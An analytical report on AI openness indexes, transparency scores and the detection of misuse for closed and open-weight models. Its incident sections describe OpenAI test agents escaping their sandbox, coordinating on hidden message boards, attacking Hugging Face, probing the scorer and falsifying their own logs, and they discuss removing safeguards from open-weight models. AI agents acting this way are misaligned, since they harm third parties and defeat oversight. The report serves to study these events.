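In February 2025 the same researchers turned their table into the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that also covers audio, video and code models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare it to the World Press Freedom Index, which combines separate measures of a country's politics, laws and culture. The database now has 15 features in the same three groups, some with demanding criteria. According to the index, a preprint has to describe all the major parts of the system, including how the developer processed the data and trained and tuned the model. For full marks on licensing, approved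 open-source licences must cover even the data sources.

By 27 August 2026 the list had more than 120 entries. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, were at the top, followed by BLOOMZ, Ai2's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. OpenAI's GPT-OSS was near the middle. Kimi K2.5, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Alibaba's Qwen were in the lower half, and xAI's Grok 2 and Proton's Lumo were in the last two places.

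A model's rank alone is weak evidence of how open it is, because the rank also depends on which other models are listed. Olmo was first on the July 2025 list and is fourth on this one, but Ai2 still publishes its data and code, and Apertus, one of the models now above it, was not on the earlier list. The list also lags behind new releases. In late August it still included Kimi K2.5, although Moonshot had released K3 in July.

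The general pattern, however, was the same in 2024 and 2026. The most open models came mostly from universities, nonprofits and research communities, and the best-known commercial models came with weights but little information about data. People can trace a model's behaviour to its source for several models near the top of the list, but not for most of the models that companies build products on.

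### How companies scored on transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies instead of releases. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. The researchers, from Stanford and other American universities, ask 100 one-point questions about each company's flagship model. Thirty-four questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release.

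Only one question is about whether the company has released the weights, so releasing them directly adds only one point. Many of the others cover facts that nobody could learn from the weights, such as what the system prompt contains, how often the company enforces its usage rules, and whether it reports incidents of misuse. Another is whether the company discloses the quantization of the model it serves, meaning how much it has compressed the model's numbers to save money. A customer who suspects a provider of quietly substituting a cheaper version would want to know this. The index is therefore more useful for assessing operator misuse than the schemes that focus on components.

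Most points are for disclosure rather than good conduct. A company that reports paying its data workers badly earns the same point as one that reports paying them well. A high score means that outsiders can judge the company, even if unfavourably.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
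| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven company reports, and six that the researchers compiled |

The average scores do not measure the same thing from year to year. For 2025, when the average fell from 58 to 41, the researchers rewrote the questions and assessed a different group of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024, when the average rose, companies could earn points by publishing new information in the reports they submitted, and they did so on an average of about 17 questions each.

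Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points between the two editions and Mistral's fell 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google, which faced the same new questions, lost between two and six. The new questions alone can't easily explain such different results.

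In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither shared information about its training data, its models' risks or its measures against them. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that serve consumers, perhaps because business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's site, puts the gap at about five to one on the questions about data and other resources.

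Companies with open flagship models scored higher on average, but they split into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Publishing weights evidently does not lead a company to explain much else. The three influential developers resemble the invented system A. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and whose flagship is not open, scored a little over 70 and resembles system B.

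The two indexes also rank DeepSeek R1 and IBM's Granite 3.3 in opposite order. The European Open Source AI Index of July 2025 ranked R1 ten places above Granite. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* covers the same two models and places IBM far above DeepSeek. Both results can be right, because the European index concentrates on what a developer releases and documents, while the Stanford index also covers topics such as energy use, data workers' pay and the enforcement of usage rules.

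Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to compare because Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did, as well as others that OpenAI did not. The two points that only OpenAI earned were for a reward programme for people who report flaws and a policy on how long the company keeps data. Unless those two points are weighted very heavily, Anthropic is the more transparent company in that edition.

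Wan and colleagues found the least information about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, so outsiders cannot tell how much to rely on those results.

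The scores partly reflect how much companies cooperated with the researchers. Companies that wrote their own reports and replied to the researchers' questions scored considerably higher, which may mean that they disclose more or only that they put more effort into the index. The scores also go out of date quickly. The 2025 edition assessed Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, and their makers have all since released newer models.

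### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming that a model is more open than it is, so an openness index can reveal it only if someone also records what the developer claims. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is closed, but OpenAI doesn't present it as open, so it isn't open-washing.

Meta's Llama models are the standard example of models called open source despite being only partly open. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse quote Meta's announcements calling both Llama 2 and Llama 3 "open source", and note that *Wired* and *Fortune* repeated the description in headlines about Llama 3. Meta had withheld the training data and most of the code, but readers could not easily learn this from the coverage. Even OpenUK, which treats the release of Llama 2 as a landmark in open innovation, says the model was "never open source".

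Proton, a Swiss privacy company, called its chatbot Lumo open source, but the European Open Source AI Index could find nothing open about it in August 2025 and described it as the least open "open" assistant ever added. Lumo was still last in the index a year later.

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is harder to judge. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that anyone can download the weights under Apache 2.0, a well-established open-source licence, but that Mistral provides no information about the training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a help page where Mistral uses the term "Open-Source models" but also says, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Customers therefore get the permission to use the model that the term promises, but those who also expect to find out what it was trained on will be disappointed.

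Even fairly open models can be accused of open-washing, or claiming to be more open than they are. The European Open Source AI Index ranked both BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and Teuken, a German model, in its top third in August 2026. Yet it calls BERT "the original sin of open-washing" and says that Teuken fell short of its makers' claims. BERT's makers published more than most developers do now, but the index's editors object that Google still claimed too much. This seems harsh, given that nobody in 2018 had agreed on what an open language model should include.

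Liesenfeld and Dingemanse link open-washing to what they call "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model with a table of favourable test results but no scientific paper. The company gets the reputation of open science without submitting to its checks. They expect the EU's exemptions to make the "open" label even more attractive. They warn that large companies may weaken the standard for openness, as they say happened when Starbucks and Nestlé adopted fair-trade coffee. They also fear that open-washing draws attention and money away from small teams that publish everything, which is plausible, though they give no figures for it.

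A detailed profile makes open-washing easier to expose, because a reader can see that the row for training data is empty. A total score gives less protection, because under the 14-feature scheme a developer could withhold the code, its documentation and both sets of training data and still score as many as 10 out of 14. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predict that companies will lobby for the easiest features to count most, and say that their own diagram of ways to turn a profile into a label could serve as a manual for lobbyists. The most misleading method they describe is to call a whole system open because it has one open feature, such as downloadable weights.

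Digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness in May 2026, according to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age*, a forum discussion among people who work on open-source law. Common terms would make false claims of openness easier to identify, but would not settle how much each component should count.

### Whether a high score has the effects people expect

All these schemes score what a developer releases or discloses. Paris and Rismani object that people value openness for its effects, such as more independence for users or better oversight, and that a release can score well without producing them. They distinguish between properties, such as a permissive licence, the actions those properties are supposed to allow, such as modifying the model, and the effects that should follow from those actions. People may lack the computers to do what the licence allows,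 and those who can modify a model may still depend on its developer to keep it working.

They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that attributes accidents to interactions across a whole system rather than to one faulty part. For example, a car's brakes and its self-driving software can each work as designed and still cause a crash together. They argue that evaluators should likewise ask who will use an open model, what laws and habits constrain those users, whether the users understand what they are allowed to do, and whether they can keep the model running in later years.

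A model's openness score can depend on decisions by more than one organisation. Ai2 makes both Olmo and Tülu, but in August 2026 Olmo was fourth in the European index and Tülu was about thirty places lower. The listed version of Tülu builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data Ai2 cannot publish.

A defender of the indexes can reply that properties are what developers control, as Paris and Rismani largely accept. Meta can decide whether to publish its training code, but not what chips cost or which countries may import them. Marking a developer down for an export ban would be unfair, and a law that did so would be hard to obey. Properties are also easier to check. An evaluator can find out on the day of release whether the data is available, but may have to wait years to learn whether a community has become more independent. An effect-based score would also have to vary by user, since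 a model that a university can adapt may be useless to a village school.

The reply works when a score is meant to hold developers to their promises. It is weaker when a government or charity pays for openness to achieve certain effects. A funder that considers only properties could spend its whole budget on models that nobody can use. Many of the effects depend on properties, because nobody can study data that a developer keeps secret, but properties alone do not guarantee them.

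*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, which the United Nations University published with support from the Asian Development Bank, recommends the Model Openness Framework as the standard for assessing how open a system is. It also recommends that funders make renewal depend on regular reports of outcomes. For a funder that wants accountability, the reports could include the number of faults that outsiders found using what the developer had released, as Goodfire did with Olmo's training data.

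## How is misuse detected when a developer keeps its model closed?

A developer that keeps its model closed can search its customers' exchanges with the model for misuse and link each exchange to an account with a sign-up date, an internet address and usually a payment method. Outsiders have no comparable way to monitor the developer.

### From account records to bans

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work of investigating misuse of its Claude models into six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The first signs may come from account records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to distil it, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.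 A busy programmer could match the average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so the campaign would have been much easier to recognise across accounts than within one. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

Anthropic screens conversations automatically with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise harmful material. They check the user's request, and they check Claude's answer before or after delivery. A check before delivery can block the answer, but a later one can only alert staff. To find misuse that looks harmless in any single exchange, the company also uses Clio, a tool that groups and summarises large numbers of conversations, and hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises single exchanges and then summarises the summaries.

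Human investigators read the conversations behind an alert and compare them with public evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-written social media posts. The posts led investigators to a supposed expert community in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia.

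If investigators or filters find a breach of the rules, the developer can close the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That is nearly 8,000 a day, too many for staff to have investigated each one at length. Anthropic's rules also forbid use from countries it doesn't serve, so the total is a poor measure of malicious use.

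A provider cannot see what people do after they move to another service, so it then depends on tips. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, Anthropic found an account that was using Claude to write Kenyan political posts in batches of exactly 50. A lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation of a network in Cambodia described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and OpenAI passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities "where appropriate", so it largely decides what to tell the police.

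Even with tips, each provider sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that the same people may use different models at different points in their work. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could read the prompts but would have had to look outside its own systems for any resulting videos.

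### Why most alarms can be false

Malicious conversations are rare, which makes screening harder than a filter's accuracy suggests. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,999 | 10,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,051 |
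| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,949 flags, about 9%, are correct. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reviewing one day's flags takes about 912 hours, or 114 people working an eight-hour shift. A provider that automatically banned every flagged user would avoid this work, but would mostly ban innocent people.

If a better filter wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent conversations and still caught 950 malicious ones, about 49% of its flags would be correct. But making an existing filter less sensitive usually causes it to miss more malicious conversations.

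A provider can also count flags per account. At the original error rate, an innocent customer who has ten conversations has about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of two or more. A customer who has ten malicious conversations will almost certainly get at least two. These figures assume that errors are random, which they aren't in practice. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or an engineer who studies malicious software for a living, may set off the same filter every day, and counting flags will make them look more suspicious.

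### What the threat reports of 2026 found

OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. All the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models except one distillation case, which involved the more capable Fable or Mythos class.

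In the most elaborate hacking case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it went undetected. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Other hackers, who Anthropic suspects belong to the criminal collective ShinyHunters, stole an organisation's API key, the password its software used to reach an AI service. They used the key to attack others for about three weeks, and account records alone would have pointed to the key's owner.

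The surveillance cases were less technical but affected a great many people. A consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system to intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks. An actor whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to track Uyghurs in Syria and to approach possible informants in Arabic, which the actor did not speak. Claude refused several requests, including one about covert interrogation, but it had already helped with much of the operation. A model's refusals therefore can't replace monitoring the whole account.

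OpenAI's report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two influence campaigns. The Iranian one invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian one set up a research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local staff apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The centre's articles were mostly original human work, so ordinary checks for AI-written text would have been of little use.

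ChatGPT's records were more revealing because the operatives had used it to write reports to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that these reports included boasts about press coverage and a reply from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI assessed the campaigns' impact and concluded that articles in established media had reached more people than fake social media accounts. Earlier in the year, the users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that disclosed how they tried to avoid detection. A more careful operation would have written these documents elsewhere, where OpenAI could not see them.

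The reports cover only the misuse that companies detected and chose to publish. Anthropic calls its own cases the most notable and novel, and writes that they "aren't typical misuse". Larger samples are also limited to misuse that was detected. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, of which 67.3% had used AI for malware and similar tools. The percentage describes banned accounts rather than attackers in general. If the company's filters detect malicious code more easily than searches for victims, writing malware will look more common than it is. A rise in cases from one year to the next could likewise mean more misuse or better detection.

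The companies also have business reasons to report some kinds of misuse. Distillation by competitors, for example, threatens a developer's income regardless of the danger it poses to the public. The account records may still be accurate, but outsiders can't inspect them and have to take the attribution on trust.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for public download, discovered an intruder in its systems. An AI system carried out the entire attack, using a malicious dataset to run commands on a Hugging Face server, collecting passwords and other credentials, and moving through several groups of machines over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the attack.

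The defenders had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to help them read it. They first sent it to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a later account, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

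Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Within hours, rather than the usual days, its analysts reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the intruder had touched. The log and the credentials in it also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face still did not know who had attacked it or which model the attacker had used.

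The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's own agents. In a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters that protect its public services. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages and used it to get online. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of solutions to the test.

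OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Agents meant to work alone had been leaving one another messages on the package server since 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem on the same server on 5 July did not learn the significance of these findings. They had the server rebuilt, which wiped the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, ran commands on the company's servers the next day, and had extensive control of several of its systems by 12 July. They took a limited amount of private data.

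METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and continued anyway, while others refused to take part.

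OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had told the public. The alert concerned suspicious activity inside OpenAI, and staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It had improved the system with hindsight by then, so the July version might have done worse.

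Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, concluded that closed models are not inherently safer. The incident supports this, since keeping the models closed did not stop them from harming another company. The incident is weaker evidence against filters. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an attack.

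The blocked requests are a harmful kind of false alarm, because defenders and attackers submit the same commands. Better analysis of the text can help only to a limited extent, so the provider needs to know who is asking. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams wider use of its models, but this helps in an emergency only if it is already in place. Both defenders and attackers can use an open-weight model without its maker's approval.

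### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face, so the incident differs from an operator deliberately deceiving its customers, but detecting either requires the same internal evidence. Hugging Face could study the commands that reached its servers, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, the test settings and the early warnings. In July, OpenAI did not disclose what data the agents had reached or how long they had access, The Record noted.

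Customers of a closed model can send it the same hundred questions every week and notice when the answers get worse, but they cannot tell whether the provider has switched to a cheaper model, changed the model's hidden instructions or made an honest mistake in an update. If a shopping assistant keeps recommending the operator's own goods, repeated tests can establish the pattern but not whether anyone ordered it.

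Claims about safeguards are hard to check for the same reason. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have recognised the incident as unsafe, but an outsider would need both the guardrails and the agents' records to repeat the test. A provider's detection rate is also hard to check. Outsiders could plant harmful conversations and see whether the provider reacts, but this would only measure how well it catches the misuse they thought to imitate.

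Outsiders can discover an unreported incident if it leaves public traces. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described some 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. It had kept quiet for weeks, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers could not have reconstructed the pages if the agents had written to a private server with no public history.

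### How far outside evaluators fill the gap

A developer can let outside experts examine a closed model without releasing it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The Hugging Face investigation examined a single event in more depth. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over several visits, instead of the planned two days. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages on the board.

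METR's team learned things that no customer could have found out. OpenAI's July statement described the agents as intent on stealing the test answers. The team concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but expected that the scorer might reject them. The agents had also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the team assessed contained successful falsifications, all small. A provider that relies on an agent's logs therefore needs to know whether the agent can alter them.

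The terms of the investigation limited what METR could establish. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's internal inquiry and planned remedies were also out of scope. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the terms of its access and state whether important cuts remained unexplained. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had cut nothing important to METR's conclusions. There was also so much material that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it called "often-unreliable".

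METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted that it worried harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, and it shows the main weakness of voluntary access, which is that a developer may not let an evaluator back in after being offended by it.

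A reader commenting on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The reader wanted the law to require such access after sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not grant it. METR has also asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Goodfire could do both with Olmo because Ai2 had published the material, but with a closed model researchers need the developer's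 consent for each request.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the researchers had done.

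Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

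The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security flaws that an attacker could use, and even well-meaning employees can mishandle them. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reasonably treats the case as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. If employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, they will probably tell evaluators less, even if these dismissals were justified. Clear written rules about what staff may share would reduce this problem, as would giving evaluators the right to request documents without relying on a sympathetic employee.

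### The privacy cost of monitoring

Screening for misuse means examining the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, reviewers who read every flagged conversation would open 9,999 innocent ones a day to find 950 malicious ones. The innocent conversations would come disproportionately from people asking about drugs, violence, weapons or computer security, some of whom have good reason to want privacy.

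Threat reports also indicate how much a provider can learn about one person. Anthropic knew that one user in China was an information security officer for the state because the user had told Claude. A company with the same access could identify a journalist's source or an employee planning to report a crime. Customers have to trust that the provider looks only for misuse, and they can't check this any more easily than they can check the model.

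Monitoring can also protect privacy. Anthropic examined its customers' use of Claude and discovered projects to surveil Uyghurs in Syria and mobile phone users in Mali, who had not agreed to this. Their interests have to count alongside those of the customers whose conversations Anthropic screens.

Providers can reduce the intrusion on customers' privacy. Automated summaries let staff look for patterns before they open any conversation, and a provider can restrict who may open one and record each time someone does. An outside auditor could inspect that record without reading the conversations. Deleting old logs would also protect customers, but it would make misuse harder to detect. A provider that kept only a week of logs could not review all of a three-week attack made with a stolen key.

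Some customers will avoid monitoring. Hugging Face saw keeping attack data on its own systems as a benefit of GLM-5.2, and a hospital or law firm might want the same for its records. Heavy monitoring can therefore drive away careful, legitimate customers as well as the criminals it is meant to catch.

How much intrusion is reasonable depends on the harm. Reading flagged conversations seems easy to justify when the filter screens for requests for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital, but harder to justify for the Kenyan political posts, which Anthropic judged had failed to reach any real people. In such cases, a provider could start with account patterns and tips from other companies, and open the conversations only if these gave it a specific reason.

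## What misuse can be detected once a model's weights are public?

Customers of a closed model can avoid the provider's monitoring only by giving up the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, they can use the model without that monitoring. They may do this to protect private data, such as a hospital's patient records, or to hide criminal activity.

### What the developer loses

When someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine, the developer has no log of requests to search and no account to close. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), researchers struggle even to learn how people use an open-weight model, partly because its use is decentralised.

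The person running the model also controls its safeguards. Filters are separate software that the user can choose not to run, and refusals learned in training are part of the weights, which the user can change. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Training a model to resist clever wording does not prevent this. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist such wording better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who host the model themselves can get round its safeguards.

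A developer cannot recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, but existing copies keep working.

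People can get past the safeguards of closed models too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to do so with xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But xAI and Google can repair those safeguards for every user at once.

### What traces remain

Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home, so many pay a hosting service to do it. The host can monitor its customers just as a closed model's provider can. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and a host could use it with any model. But each host decides how closely to monitor its customers, and a customer banned by one host can rent the same model from another.

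Some users rent chips from a cloud company and install the model themselves. The company knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what they ask the model. These records could help the police once they have a suspect, but they are unlikely to reveal a crime on their own, because a rented machine uses chips and electricity in much the same way whether the model is writing malicious software or invoices.

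Repositories, the websites that distribute models, can inspect uploads and remove models whose uploaders advertise them for harmful purposes, but new versions keep appearing. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Repositories can count downloads but can't observe how a model is used, and a single download may serve a whole company or never be used.

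Developers can also mark a model's output with an imperceptible pattern in the text or image, or with a label attached to the file. AISI says that people can remove these marks but that they still help researchers study how AI-made content spreads. Marks are more useful for images that circulate in public than for a malicious program that nobody sees until it runs. A mark on a faked photograph might reveal that a model made it, but not who asked for it.

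An investigator who seizes a suspect's computer could use marks in the weights to identify the model on it, or could compare the model with known releases to find out what it was derived from. AISI likens these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because a determined person can avoid leaving the evidence but not everybody does.

Finally, investigators can work backwards from the harm. They can examine victims' server logs, banks' payment records and suspects' computers, and they can question accomplices. Hugging Face reconstructed July's attack from its own logs, although it could not tell from them who was behind it. This approach works best when the harm leaves evidence. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which investigators could establish because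 the images and the tools circulate. Investigators have no comparable evidence of a fraudster's private drafts or of a failed attempt that the victim never noticed.

### An illustration of the drop in detection

A simple formula, meant as an illustration rather than an estimate, combines these traces. Let h be the share of misuse that takes place on monitored services. Those services detect a share d of it, and everyone else detects a share e of the misuse that happens elsewhere. Then

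share of misuse detected = h·d + (1 − h)·e.

Suppose monitored services catch half of the misuse they host (d = 0.5) and other investigators catch 5% of the misuse elsewhere (e = 0.05). All misuse of a closed model passes through a monitored service, so h = 1 and the detected share is 50%. If the developer publishes the weights and only 10% of misuse stays on monitored services (h = 0.1), the detected share falls to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

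| Share of misuse on monitored services (h) | Share of misuse detected |
|---|---|
| 1 (closed model) | 50% |
| 0.9 | 45.5% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 5% |

Each 10% of misuse that moves off monitored services lowers the total by 4.5 percentage points. The hosted share, h, may stay high for years if a model is too large for most people to run, or if hosts offer it so cheaply that few people bother to run it themselves. It will fall as chips get cheaper and people make smaller copies of the model.

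Releasing the weights immediately and sharply lowers a careful criminal's chance of being detected. The day before the release, that person could use the model only where the chance of detection was 50%. The day after, they can run it privately, where the chance is 5%, even if everyone else keeps using a hosting service. The average chance of detection may fall more slowly, but the developer cannot make people who run the model privately return to a hosting service.

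The formula also suggests where extra effort would help most. With h at 0.1, improving detection on hosting services from 50% to 90% raises the total from 9.5% to only 13.5%, while improving detection elsewhere from 5% to 10% raises it to 14%. So after a release, spending on police work and victims' own defences may achieve more than spending on better filters, though this depends entirely on the invented figures.

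A share does not measure the number of cases. If a release doubled misuse from 1,000 cases to 2,000, undetected cases would rise from 500 to 1,810. The formula also considers only one model, whereas a criminal can switch models. A closed provider's filters work just as well after a rival publishes comparable weights, but the people they would have caught can now use the rival's model instead.

### The case of GLM-5.3

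Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model capable enough at hacking to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them almost without conditions.

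The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an assessment on 17 September. According to Vonk's summary, the tests included ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, and ExploitGym, the set of tasks OpenAI's agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure.

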